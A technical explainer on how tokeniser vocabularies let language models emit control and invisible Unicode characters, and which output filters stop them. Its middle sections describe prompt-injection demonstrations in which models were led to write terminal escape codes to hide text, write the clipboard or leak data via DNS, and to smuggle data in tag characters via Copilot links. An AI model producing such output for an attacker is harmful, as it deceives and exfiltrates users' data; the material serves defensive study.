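# Control characters in language-model output: how tokeniser vocabularies allow them and what output filters can stop

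## What are control characters, and how does a language model write text?

A control character instructs a device or program instead of showing a symbol. Examples are the line feed, which ends a line of text, and the escape character, which begins commands to a terminal, the text window in which programmers run software. Computers store control characters and letters in the same stream of numbers and distinguish them only by their numeric values.

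A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Whether a control character from its output reaches a terminal, a browser or a database depends on which pieces are available to the model, which of them it outputs, and how other software processes the text along the way.

### The ASCII control characters

Most of the control characters that still matter date from the era of the teleprinter, a typewriter that prints text received over a wire. ASCII, the American character code of the 1960s, numbers 128 characters from 0 to 127. According to Wikipedia, 95 are printable and 33 are control codes, most of which are now obsolete. *ASCII format for Network Interchange* (Cerf, 1969) proposed the code for traffic between computers on an early network, and its definitions are largely about moving a printing position and punching tape. The table gives five of these definitions.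 Byte values from here on are in hexadecimal (base sixteen), where two digits cover the 256 values of one byte.

| Character | Byte | Definition in 1969 | Common use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null (NUL) | 00 | Filler, for time or for the medium | Ends a string in the C language |
| Backspace (BS) | 08 | Move one printing space back on the same line | Moves a terminal's cursor back |
| Line feed (LF) | 0A | Move to the next printing line | Ends a line in a text file |
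| Carriage return (CR) | 0D | Move to the first position on the same line | Ends a line in Windows files, together with LF |
| Escape (ESC) | 1B | Change the meaning of a limited number of characters that follow | Opens commands to a terminal |

The seven bits of Delete (DEL, byte 7F) are all ones. On perforated tape this meant a hole in every position, and operators used it to erase mistakes. Cerf notes that, strictly speaking, DEL is not a control character, though nearly everyone has since counted it as one.

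Tab (byte 09), line feed and carriage return are ordinary in text, and stripping the line feeds from a program's source code would ruin it. The other thirty control characters rarely belong in prose or code. ESC (byte 1B) is the most important of these because it changes how a program interprets the characters after it. For example, byte 41 is normally a capital A, but in the bytes 1B 41 the ESC makes it part of a command. A series of characters that starts with ESC, and that a terminal executes instead of displaying, is called an escape sequence.

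### Code points and UTF-8

ASCII does not include é or Korean characters. Unicode, the standard that replaced the many national character codes, gives every character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) counts 149,813 characters in Unicode 15.1, released in September 2023. The first 128 code points are the ASCII characters with their original numbers, so ESC is U+001B.

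Code points run up to U+10FFFF, but a byte has only 256 possible values, so software needs a rule for encoding code points as bytes. The usual rule is UTF-8. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5% of websites used it in 2025. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. The first, called the lead byte, shows how many bytes the character takes, and any continuation bytes carry the rest of its code point.

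| Code points | Lead byte | Continuation bytes | Bit pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 00 to 7F | none | 0xxxxxxx |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | C2 to DF | one | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | E0 to EF | two | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | F0 to F4 | three | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |

Continuation bytes lie between 80 and BF. After the lead bytes E0, ED, F0 and F4, the next byte has a narrower range. This rules out needlessly long byte sequences, numbers above U+10FFFF, and a block of code points that Unicode reserves for another encoding.

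Thirteen byte values never occur in UTF-8: C0, C1, and F5 through FF. The Unicode Consortium derives this list from its table of permitted sequences. C0 and C1 could only begin a two-byte encoding of a character that already fits in one byte. F5, F6 and F7 would begin encodings of numbers above Unicode's maximum, and the values from F8 up match no UTF-8 pattern. The ban on second encodings of the same character matters for security. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, warns that a naive decoder may turn the bytes C0 80 into NUL, and a check that looked only for the byte 00 would miss it.

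Yergeau also points out that in correct UTF-8 a byte from 00 to 7F can stand only for its ASCII character, which makes control characters much easier to find. The byte 1B is always ESC, for example, so a program can find every ESC by searching for that one byte. Searching for a single byte from 80 up is less reliable. The byte 9B is the number of an old terminal command, but it is also the second byte of the Cyrillic capital Л (D0 9B).

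### C1 controls and invisible format characters

That command belongs to a second set of controls, called C1, which engineers added when character codes grew from seven bits to eight. The first set, C0, is the ASCII range from 00 to 1F. C1 occupies U+0080 to U+009F. Aivisto's *Control characters in ASCII and Unicode* (2019) lists NEL ("next line") at 85 and CSI ("control sequence introducer") at 9B. Some terminals treat CSI the same as ESC followed by an opening square bracket.

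CSI, U+009B, is the single byte 9B in an eight-bit code and the two bytes C2 9B in UTF-8. Yergeau's procedure derives those two bytes from the number 9B, which is 10011011 in binary. That is one bit too many for the one-byte row of the table, so the two-byte row applies. The last six bits, 011011, fill the continuation byte and make it 10011011, or 9B. The remaining bits, padded with zeros to 00010, fill the lead byte and make it 11000010, or C2.

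C0, DEL and C1 together make up 65 code points. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the Unicode Standard gives a meaning to only ten of these, including tab, line feed, carriage return and NEL. The meaning of the others generally depends on the application, with an older international standard, ISO/IEC 6429, as the fallback. This makes it hard to list dangerous characters, since one program may ignore a byte that another treats as an instruction.

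Unicode also has many invisible format characters, which show nothing but carry information or change layout. They are not control characters in the sense of C0 and C1, and a filter that knows only those 65 code points will let all of them through. Three groups come up most often:

- Text-direction controls exist for mixing scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew with scripts that run from left to right. U+202E, the right-to-left override, makes the characters after it display in reverse order. Its bytes are E2 80 AE.
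- Zero-width characters mark places where a line may break, or where letters should or should not join. U+200B, the zero width space, serves languages such as Thai that put no visible space between words.
- Tag characters, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, include invisible counterparts of the printable ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium introduced them for labelling the language of a text, has since deprecated that use, and keeps them for certain emoji.

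Most of these characters have legitimate uses. The joiners U+200C and U+200D affect spelling in some Indic scripts and the shape of words in Persian, and the Unicode Consortium cautions that indiscriminate filtering can remove distinctions that matter to readers.

### From prompt to screen

A language model handles numbers, each of which stands for a token, a piece of text or bytes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its developers chose the vocabulary before they trained the model, so the vocabulary is the first of three places where someone can stop a character. If no token or combination of tokens produces a character, the model cannot write it, whatever the prompt.

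When a user types "Hello world", software first encodes the text as eleven bytes: 48 65 6C 6C 6F 20 77 6F 72 6C 64. A tokeniser then cuts the bytes into pieces that are in its vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. Karpathy and Turgutlu give the result for GPT-2 as two tokens, 15496 and 995, the second of which includes the space. The tokeniser can also cut within a word, and it splits "Tokenization" in two.

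Each token number picks out a row in a large table of learned values, and the rows pass through the layers of the network. What comes out is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which expresses how well that token would continue the text. GPT-2 computes 50,257 scores each time. Software turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

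*p_i* = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A random draw with these probabilities selects the next token. Software appends it to the text and the cycle starts again, until the model picks a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit.

The draw is the second place to stop a character. An exponential is never zero, so in plain sampling every token with a finite score has some chance of being selected, including a token for ESC in ordinary text. That chance may be tiny, but software can make it exactly zero by setting the token's score to minus infinity before the draw. This rule is called a logit mask, and only someone who runs the model, or controls the settings of the service that runs it, can apply one.

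The chosen tokens then have to become text again, in two steps that are easy to confuse. Detokenising joins the tokens' bytes end to end, and a second step interprets those bytes as UTF-8 characters. Firestone and colleagues insist on separating the steps because joining bytes token by token gives the same result as joining them all at once, whereas interpreting them token by token may not. Their example is the Devanagari letter अ, whose bytes are E0 A4 85. One of OpenAI's tokenisers puts E0 A4 in one token and 85 in the next, and neither is a character by itself. Chat software usually displays text while the model is still writing, so a program that interprets each token's bytes on arrival will show the replacement character U+FFFD (a question mark in a black diamond) where the letter should be. Several widely used serving programs had this bug. The common remedy is to hold bytes back until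 they complete a character.

This interpretation step does not remove control characters. The byte 1B is valid UTF-8 on its own, so it passes through immediately. Characters that take several bytes can be split across tokens. A model with single-byte tokens can write U+009B as two tokens, C2 and then 9B, and U+202E as three, so no single token contains the whole character. Blocking these characters as tokens are drawn therefore requires tracking more than one token at a time.

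Finally, the text goes to another program, such as a terminal, a web page, a database, or a parser that expects a particular format. The third place to stop a control character is just before this handover, when software can sanitise the finished text, which means removing, replacing or visibly encoding anything the recipient should not get. Sanitising requires no access to the model, so a developer using somebody else's model can still do it.

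### Special tokens are something else

Model developers reserve some tokens, called special tokens, to mark structure, such as where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They serve a similar purpose to ASCII's "start of text" and "end of transmission" characters, which is perhaps why some documentation gives them a confusingly similar name. *Control Tokens*, from the French AI company Mistral, uses that term throughout, and Google's notebook *Sentencepiece python module example* uses "control symbols". Unlike a control character, a special token is a reserved number in the vocabulary that has a meaning for the model and the software around it but not for a terminal.

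Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows the difference with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is a single token, number 32001. When the marker is entered as ordinary text, for example by a user, the tokeniser can be set to split it into six tokens with no structural meaning. By default, however, the tokeniser converts the typed text into token 32001, which lets an outsider forge a turn in the conversation. This is a security problem with the model's input. If the marker appears in the output as text, the reader sees odd punctuation and a word.

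ESC, by contrast, has an ordinary token in a typical vocabulary. The model can generate this token like any other, and the ESC byte then appears in the output. An option that hides special tokens when the software assembles the text therefore does not remove ESC.

### Raw and escaped forms

A model can also mention a control character without writing one. The raw form of ESC is the byte 1B. An escaped form is a printable spelling of it, such as the six characters `\u001b`, whose bytes are 5C 75 30 30 31 62. Other spellings are `\x1b` and `\033` in many programming languages, and `%1B` in a web address. (Programmers call these spellings "escape sequences" too, after the backslash that opens them, which is a different sense from the commands that a terminal obeys.)

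The escaped form is harmless when printed as it stands, because a terminal shows a backslash, a letter and four more characters. A model will normally write this form when it explains how to print coloured text or writes a program to do it.

The escaped form is harmless only until something decodes it. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, forbids raw C0 controls inside strings, so a string containing ESC must write it as the six characters `\u001b`. The receiving JSON parser correctly replaces them with the single byte 1B and passes that to the next step. The model produced only printable ASCII, so a check for raw control bytes before the parser would have found nothing to remove.

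## What can a control character in model output do?

A control character has no effect until a program acts on it, so the harm it can do depends on which program receives the text. A browser shows an escape character (ESC) as an empty box or not at all, but a terminal executes the command that follows it. Browsers and terminals usually handle a null character (NUL) without trouble, but a database may refuse to store it.

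### Terminals

Terminals receive commands and text in the same stream, an arrangement called in-band signalling. A modern terminal is a program that imitates a physical device, usually the VT100 or one of its successors from the Digital Equipment Corporation. To print a word in red, a program sends an escape sequence, then the word, then another sequence that restores the old colour. Nothing in the stream identifies where a sequence came from, so the terminal handles it the same way whether it was written by the program's author, generated by a language model, or copied by the model from a stranger's file.

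Most escape sequences are useful, such as those that set colours, move the cursor, clear the screen or change the window's title. jvns.ca's *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) gives the example of OSC 52, which lets a program on a remote machine copy text to the clipboard of the user's own computer. Attackers can also use these commands to deceive users. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, treats changed colours as a low-severity attack, but it also lists cleared screens and fake prompts.

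Backspaces can disguise text without any ESC character. On screen, the character after a backspace overwrites the one before the backspace. In a demonstration on security researcher David Leadbeater's site, dgl.cx, a short script looks like a command to print "good" but prints "evil" when run. The viewer `less`, which the version-control program Git uses by default to show code changes, also applies backspaces, so a reviewer can miss text in the same way.

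Attacks of this kind are much older than language models. Leadbeater traces one back to a 1994 issue of the hacker magazine *Phrack*. In November 2024 the researcher Leon Derczynski described how language models can output escape codes, which makes the models a new source of the bytes these attacks use. A week later, in December, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined what an attacker could do with that finding in *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

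Rehberger wrote a small command-line program that sent a file to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the answer. The user wanted a summary, but the file came from an attacker and contained instructions for the model (prompt injection). The model followed them and included escape sequences in its answer, which made the terminal beep and flash coloured text. A malicious web page had a similar effect, and also moved the cursor and cleared the screen. Rehberger then turned to more harmful effects.

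| Effect | Possible harm | What limited it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | The user does not see part of the answer | Support varies between terminals |
| Clipboard write | The user pastes a command that someone else chose | Most terminals he tested removed the final line break |
| Clickable link | The link's address carries data from the conversation to an attacker | Apple's Terminal has no such links; the terminal in the editor VS Code asks before opening one |
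| DNS lookup | Data leaves without any click | Specific to Apple's Terminal |

The line break matters because a shell, the program that runs typed commands, executes a command as soon as it receives a line break. If the terminal removes the line break, the pasted command waits for the user to press Enter. Some terminals left it in, and in those Rehberger got code to run as soon as the user pasted it.

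The DNS leak uses the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Apple's Terminal accepts an escape sequence that reports the current folder as an address, which can include the name of a machine. According to Leadbeater, who had described the flaw in 2023, the terminal appears to look up the name to check whether it belongs to the user's own computer. The query goes to the name servers for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore have the model put a secret into the name, and then read the secret in the server's records.

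Rehberger found that the lookup still worked. For this test he had Google's Gemini produce the sequence by running code, which was more reliable than having the model write the characters directly. He also noticed that models can read control characters, so an attacker can put raw codes in a document and ask the model to repeat them.

He ran most of these tests on his own program, which printed model output unfiltered. They show that an outsider's document can control a terminal through a model. Whether this can happen in a given product depends on how the product processes the model's output before printing it.

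### When a terminal types

The most serious attacks use the replies that terminals send. A terminal answers some queries, such as those about the window's size, and the answer arrives in the same stream as the user's keystrokes. An attacker who can choose what the answer contains can in effect type as the user. Leadbeater calls this "echoback".

The security researcher HD Moore published an example in 2003. One sequence set the window's title to a command, a second made the terminal report its title, and text on screen prompted the user to press Enter. Nearly all terminals have since turned title reports off by default, but in 2022 Leadbeater found three that still had them on. One of them, ConEmu for Windows, also accepted control characters in the title, so the command ran without the user doing anything. His audit in 2022 and 2023 led to ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software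 vulnerabilities) for terminal flaws that could let an attacker run code.

*Déjà vu* (Leadbeater, 2024) showed that Ghostty 1.0.0, a new terminal, repeated an old mistake in its title feature that allowed code execution. Because the terminal runs on the user's own machine, a compromised remote server could send the control sequence and then arrange for the terminal's reply to arrive locally as if the user had typed it.

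A more recent flaw affected iTerm2, a popular terminal for the Mac. NVD's *CVE-2026-41253*, an entry in the US national vulnerability database, describes how displaying a text file could run code in versions up to 3.6.9. iTerm2 has a feature that exchanges messages with remote machines, and it accepted those messages from any text on the screen. The attack also requires a malicious file with a particular kind of name in the current folder, which makes it considerably harder, though a downloaded code repository could supply the file. Calif, the security firm that published an account of the flaw, worked on it with OpenAI. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed exploitation as proof of concept on 20 April 2026.

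Model output alone can therefore still run code only if the terminal is flawed or unusually configured, but it can hide text in a terminal that works as designed.

### Command-line AI tools

Programmers increasingly use AI agents inside a terminal, where the agent reads files, calls other tools and asks for permission before it acts. The user decides whether to give permission based on what the screen shows, but the agent's model works from the underlying text. Escape codes can make the screen show something different from that text.

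In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed how ANSI terminal codes could hide text from a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. The firm's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* describes a malicious tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call outside tools. The tool returned a harmless description of the user's computers plus one sentence in white letters, which the user could not see on a white terminal background. The model read the sentence and later advised the user to download software from the attacker's server.

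Version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter escape codes from tool descriptions or tool output. Trail of Bits described three further tricks: moving the cursor up to overwrite an instruction with a fake security report, clearing the screen after a long passage, and showing a link whose visible address differed from its real one. The white-text trick fails on a dark background, but the other three do not depend on colour. The test covered one version from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current releases.

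In this attack the control characters came from the tool, and the model only read them. A terminal processes control characters the same way whether they come from a model or a tool, so a developer who cleans the model's answers but prints tool output raw leaves the same vulnerability in place. Three advisories from 2026 concern command-line tools that printed text from other sources without cleaning it.

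OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent. Until a fix in late March, escape codes in an outside tool's title could reach the approval prompt and the permission log, so an attacker could change what the user seemed to be approving. The fix cleaned titles at their source and extended an existing filter, which had missed some sequences. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), the flaw is not on the US list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

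In May, *CVE-2026-47090* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a subtler mistake in Claude HUD, a plug-in for Claude Code. The plug-in builds clickable links from the current folder's name and the address of a code branch, but it didn't remove control characters from either. A name that contained the closing sequence ended the link early, and the terminal treated the rest as new commands. INCIBE lists forged prompts and clipboard writes among the effects, but rates the severity as low.

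GitHub's official command-line program is the case closest to model output. Before version 2.97.0, several of its commands printed outside content unfiltered, including text from "agent tasks", the jobs that users hand to a coding agent. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026), the effects range from cosmetic changes to running commands on some terminals. GitHub had already fixed the same problem in one command under an earlier CVE, and the August entry covers the fix for the others. A program can print text in many places, and it stays vulnerable if any of them is missed.

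Trail of Bits recommends replacing every byte 1B (ESC) before text reaches the terminal because, it says, all sequences that modern terminals recognise start with that byte. But Leadbeater's audit found that a few terminals, including Kitty, WezTerm and those built on the VTE library, accept C1 controls by default, and these can begin a command without ESC. BASHing data 2 (2025), a blog on cleaning data, reports that every terminal emulator its author tried obeyed C1 controls. The two accounts disagree about how common this behaviour is, probably because they cover different terminals, but either one shows that the recommendation is incomplete.

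### Databases and logs

NUL causes trouble because programs mark the end of a string in different ways. If a model writes "Hello", a NUL and " world", a C string function reads five characters and stops at the NUL. Python and Java store the length separately, so they read all twelve characters, including the NUL.

A NUL can cause harm when a string passes from a program that reads all of it to one that stops at the NUL. For example, a check may approve a file name because the full string ends in `.txt`, but a C library then opens the file named by only the characters before the NUL. Many languages now reject file names that contain a NUL for this reason.

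The PostgreSQL database does not accept NUL in text. Much of its code handles text as C strings, so it reports an error instead of risking a shortened value. If a JSON document contains NUL in its escaped form, `\u0000`, the timing of the error depends on the column type. A `jsonb` column parses the document on arrival and rejects the escape. A `json` column stores the document unchanged, so the error appears only when a later query tries to extract the string. SQLite, a small database built into many phones and browsers, will store a string containing a NUL, but its `length` function counts only the characters before the NUL.

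The damage here is mostly lost data, and nobody gains control of a machine this way. An application that saves a whole conversation in one step could lose all of it because of a single byte, and an outsider who can make a model write that byte could cause the failure repeatedly.

Some software also uses NUL to guess whether data is text. The download program curl looks for a NUL before printing to a terminal and holds back data that seems to be binary. Escape codes without a NUL still reach the terminal, so an attacker can easily defeat this test, as Leadbeater points out. Curl's developers never meant it as a security measure.

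A program may write model output to a log file, where control characters do nothing until an administrator displays the file, perhaps weeks later and on a machine with more privileges. STÖK (2023), in slides for the Black Hat security conference, showed that the standard tools `cat`, `grep`, `tail` and `awk` all pass escape codes from a log file to the terminal. If a log keeps one event per line, even an ordinary line feed in the output can make the text after it look like a separate event.

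Some logging software now handles control characters itself. One Rust library, whose source code is on Searchfox, writes ESC, several other C0 controls, DEL and the C1 range in printable form. A later section covers this and other ways to clean finished text.

### Chat windows

In a browser chat window, which does not execute terminal commands, the trouble comes from invisible format characters, especially tag characters, which can spell out a message the reader does not see. Each tag character's code is its ASCII counterpart's code plus E0000 in hexadecimal. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* decodes a phrase ending in U+E004C, U+E006F and U+E0067. Without the leading E00, these are 4C, 6F and 67, the ASCII codes for "Log".

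In January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions hidden in invisible characters in pasted text. His example made it generate an image. Rehberger's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, published on Embrace The Red days later, showed that ChatGPT could also write invisible text. He set up a version of ChatGPT that did this on request, and his decoder recovered the message from the copied answer.

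Hidden text in an answer is of little use to an attacker unless it leaves the conversation. Rehberger found a way to get it out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An email with injected instructions made Copilot search for other messages, such as one containing a login code for the workplace chat service Slack. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* explains that Microsoft had already closed an earlier route, in which the chat window automatically loaded an image from the attacker's server, so Rehberger used a link instead. Copilot added the stolen data to the end of the link's address as tag characters, which the user could not see, and clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft patched the flaw in 2024, though SC Media reported that Rehberger did not know how.

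Other invisible characters can also encode hidden text. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol, so each can stand for one byte value. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* uses only two characters, U+2062 for a binary 0 and U+2064 for a 1. The letter A, 01000001 in binary, takes eight of these characters, or 24 bytes in UTF-8, compared with four bytes as a single tag character. A filter that removes only tag characters will miss this encoding. However, the attacker has to explain it to the model or let the model run code, whereas many models can read tag characters without an explanation.

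When the output is program code, text-direction controls can make a line display in a different order from the one a compiler reads. Hive Security describes how this can make malicious code look like a comment to a reviewer. The trick dates from 2021 and does not depend on a language model, but a coding assistant that copies such characters from an existing file would pass them on.

Hive Security also reports that a campaign called Glassworm compromised more than 150 GitHub repositories in 2025 and 2026, using invisible characters in ordinary-looking changes. The attackers hid code in source files and did not need a model to write it. This is the only account here of real attacks, since the Copilot leak and the terminal attacks on AI tools described above are researchers' demonstrations or vendors' advisories.

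Vendors have responded unevenly. Rehberger mentions that a few made fixes in their APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. In September 2025 the security company FireTail tested six assistants with hidden tag characters. Cyber Security News reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove them, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes one of FireTail's examples, a calendar invitation with a harmless visible title and hidden text that Gemini took in when it read the event to the user. Google told FireTail that it would take no action.

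A related test, FireTail (2026), hid text in an emoji. The method worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. Both tests measured only whether hidden instructions get into an assistant, so an assistant could pass them and still write invisible characters in its answers.

A result for a chat product also may not apply to the model inside it. FireTail listed Claude among the safe assistants, but Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* shows a coding assistant built on Claude models acting on tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed the same problem in its coding agent Amp. This suggests that at least part of the protection is in the software around the model, so each developer who builds on the model has to add it.

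Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their APIs and found that they handled hidden instructions very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 16.9% of cases without tools and in 71.2% when it could run Python code. Most of those cases included hints about the hidden text. With neither hints nor tools, no model followed the instructions in more than 1.1% of cases. An attacker who controls a tool's description may be able to supply such hints, but one who controls only a web page or an email usually cannot. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, found that tag characters in tool descriptions reach the model but are invisible to the user on the approval screen.

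## Why do most vocabularies contain every control byte?

A terminal can act on an escape character (ESC) in a model's answer only if the model can produce one. Most current models can, because their designers wanted a vocabulary that can represent any text. The simplest way to get one is to give each of the 256 byte values its own token, including those of the ASCII control characters.

### Characters, bytes and the "unknown" token

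A vocabulary could instead have one token per character. Karpathy and Turgutlu build one from a file of Shakespeare, which contains 65 different characters. It fails on text containing any other character, because the table that turns characters into numbers has no entry for it. Many older tokenisers avoid this failure by replacing every character they lack with a single "unknown" token. The software keeps running, but later steps can't distinguish a Korean syllable from an ESC if the vocabulary lacks both.

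Giving every Unicode character its own token would make the vocabulary very large, and the vocabulary would be out of date as soon as Unicode added more characters. According to a comment in GPT-2's source code, decent coverage of a ten-billion-token dataset takes around 5,000 characters, a large share of a typical vocabulary of 32,000. The blog post *Representation of Byte-Level Byte Pair Encoding Tokens* reproduces the comment and explains the code around it.

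UTF-8 can encode any character as bytes, so 256 byte tokens cover all of Unicode, including characters that future versions will add. But using only byte tokens makes token sequences very long. One paragraph in Karpathy and Turgutlu's lesson has 533 characters and takes 608 tokens if each byte is a token. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and the computation needed rises steeply as the number of tokens grows.

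Byte-pair encoding (BPE) represents text in fewer tokens by adding frequent sequences to the vocabulary. Byte-level BPE starts from all 256 possible byte values. GPT-2 used it in 2019, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces much of current tokeniser design back to that model.

### Training on a string that contains ESC

BPE training repeats one operation: find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, and add a new token that stands for the pair. A short piece of terminal output is enough to show it. The sequence `ESC[1m` turns bold type on and `ESC[0m` turns it off, so a program can print a bold a, a normal b and a bold c with these fifteen bytes:

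1B 5B 31 6D 61 1B 5B 30 6D 62 1B 5B 31 6D 63

Before training, the vocabulary has 256 tokens. Karpathy and Turgutlu number each by its byte value, so ESC is token 27 and the first token added in training is 256. In the table, dots separate the tokens.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | New token | The string afterwards | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | ESC · [ · 1 · m · a · ESC · [ · 0 · m · b · ESC · [ · 1 · m · c | 15 |
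| First | ESC and [ (three times) | 256, `ESC[` | ESC[ · 1 · m · a · ESC[ · 0 · m · b · ESC[ · 1 · m · c | 12 |
| Second | ESC[ and 1 (twice) | 257, `ESC[1` | ESC[1 · m · a · ESC[ · 0 · m · b · ESC[1 · m · c | 10 |
| Third | ESC[1 and m (twice) | 258, `ESC[1m` | ESC[1m · a · ESC[ · 0 · m · b · ESC[1m · c | 8 |

(At the second merge the pair "1 and m" also occurs twice. The code takes whichever pair it reached first.)

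After three merges the vocabulary has 259 tokens. Token 27 no longer appears in the string, because every ESC is now part of a longer token, but it is still in the vocabulary. Token 0, the null character, is also still in the vocabulary, although it never appeared in the string. BPE training only adds tokens, and Land and Bartolo note that every model they tested kept the original tokens after a merge.

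Real training runs work the same way on far more text. *Pruned BPE* (2026) gives the number of merges as

*N*_required = *N*_visible − 256 − *N*_reserved,

where *N*_visible is the size of the finished vocabulary and *N*_reserved the number of special tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and one special token, which leaves exactly 50,000 merges. The method that *Pruned BPE* proposes changes which of the learned tokens end up in the final vocabulary, but the 256 byte tokens keep fixed places in it.

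These leftover byte tokens are what makes the tokeniser lossless. Suppose a user's text contains ESC followed by a closing square bracket, which opens the command that sets a window's title. The pair never occurred in the training string, so no merge applies, and the tokeniser falls back on tokens 27 and 93. In the worst case it uses one token per byte. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) defines a tokeniser formally as a vocabulary with an encoder, which turns byte strings into tokens, and a decoder, which turns them back. In those terms, for every byte string *x*,

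decode(encode(*x*)) = *x*.

Decoding tokens and then encoding the text does not always return the same tokens. Tokens 27 and 91 decode to `ESC[`, but encoding `ESC[` gives the single token 256. A model can output token sequences that the encoder would not produce, so with this small vocabulary it can write `ESC[1m` in four ways: as four single bytes, or starting with token 256, 257 or 258. Blocking only token 27 leaves the last three possible.

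### Where ESC is in GPT-2's vocabulary file

GPT-2 numbers its bytes in a different order, and its vocabulary file does not contain the bytes themselves. OpenAI's BPE code worked on text strings, and spaces and control characters broke it, so the programmers gave every byte a printable stand-in. For 188 bytes, the character whose code point equals the byte's value is visible, so that character is the stand-in. The other 68 get characters from U+0100 upwards, in order.

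| Bytes | How many | Stand-in | GPT-2 token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 7E | 94 | The character with the same number | 0 to 93 |
| A1 to AC | 12 | The character with the same number | 94 to 105 |
| AE to FF | 82 | The character with the same number | 106 to 187 |
| 00 to 20 | 33 | U+0100 to U+0120 | 188 to 220 |
| 7F to A0 | 34 | U+0121 to U+0142 | 221 to 254 |
| AD | 1 | U+0143 | 255 |

The ASCII control characters and the space thus move up by 100 in hexadecimal, except DEL, which moves up by A2. ESC, byte 1B, becomes U+011B, the Czech letter ě. The line feed (0A) becomes Ċ, and the space (20) becomes Ġ. In the vocabulary of Qwen 3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, 53,021 of 151,669 tokens begin with Ġ.

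The token number of ESC follows from the table. The 188 bytes that keep their own character take the numbers 0 to 187, so the null character is 188. ESC has the decimal value 27 and comes 27 places later, at 188 + 27 = 215.

Published code and data agree with this. *tiktoken-rust 0.2.1*, a Rust version of OpenAI's tokeniser library, begins its list of bytes with the same three ranges. Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a study of tokens that GPT models had trouble repeating, gives token numbers 214 for byte 1A and 216 for byte 1C, which leaves 215 for 1B. Its numbers for tab (197) and carriage return (201) also fit the formula.

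The token number for ESC depends on the vocabulary. It is 215 in one vocabulary, 216 in another of the same format that numbers every byte token one higher, and 27 in Karpathy and Turgutlu's numbering. A rule that bans token 215 is therefore safe only for the vocabulary its author checked.

The stand-ins also make ESC easy to overlook. A developer checking whether a model can write ESC might search its vocabulary file for the byte 1B or the escaped form `\u001b`, but would find neither. The entry is `ě`, which some files spell `\u011b`. Vocabulary files for OpenAI's tiktoken library instead use base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as printable characters, so ESC appears as `Gw==`.

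The GPT-2 convention stores ESC as `ě`, which readers can mistake for the Czech letter. That letter consists of the bytes C4 9B in UTF-8, so the convention stores it as `ÄĽ`. People have misread these files. In the forum thread *Which encoding does GPT2 vocabulary file use?*, a user of a Russian model suspected that someone had saved the vocabulary in the wrong encoding, and was puzzled that the model worked anyway.

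A reliable check first converts every vocabulary entry back to bytes. It subtracts hexadecimal 100 from stand-ins between U+0100 and U+0120, subtracts hexadecimal A2 from those between U+0121 and U+0142, and converts U+0143 to AD. It can then search for the byte 1B anywhere in the entry, including in the middle of longer tokens.

### Longer tokens that contain control bytes

Most tokenisers cut the text into chunks before applying BPE, then merge only within a chunk. Whether a control byte can end up in a longer token depends largely on this chunking step. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) points out that the step determines which tokens the vocabulary can contain.

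OpenAI added the step to GPT-2 because plain BPE wasted tokens on combinations such as "dog." and "dog!". Its pattern puts letters, digits, white space and all other symbols into separate chunks, though a space may join the chunk after it. ESC counts as a symbol, like the square bracket, because it is not a letter, digit or white space. The pattern therefore cuts `ESC[1ma` into `ESC[`, `1` and `ma`. This rule would still allow the first merge in the example but would prevent the second and third.

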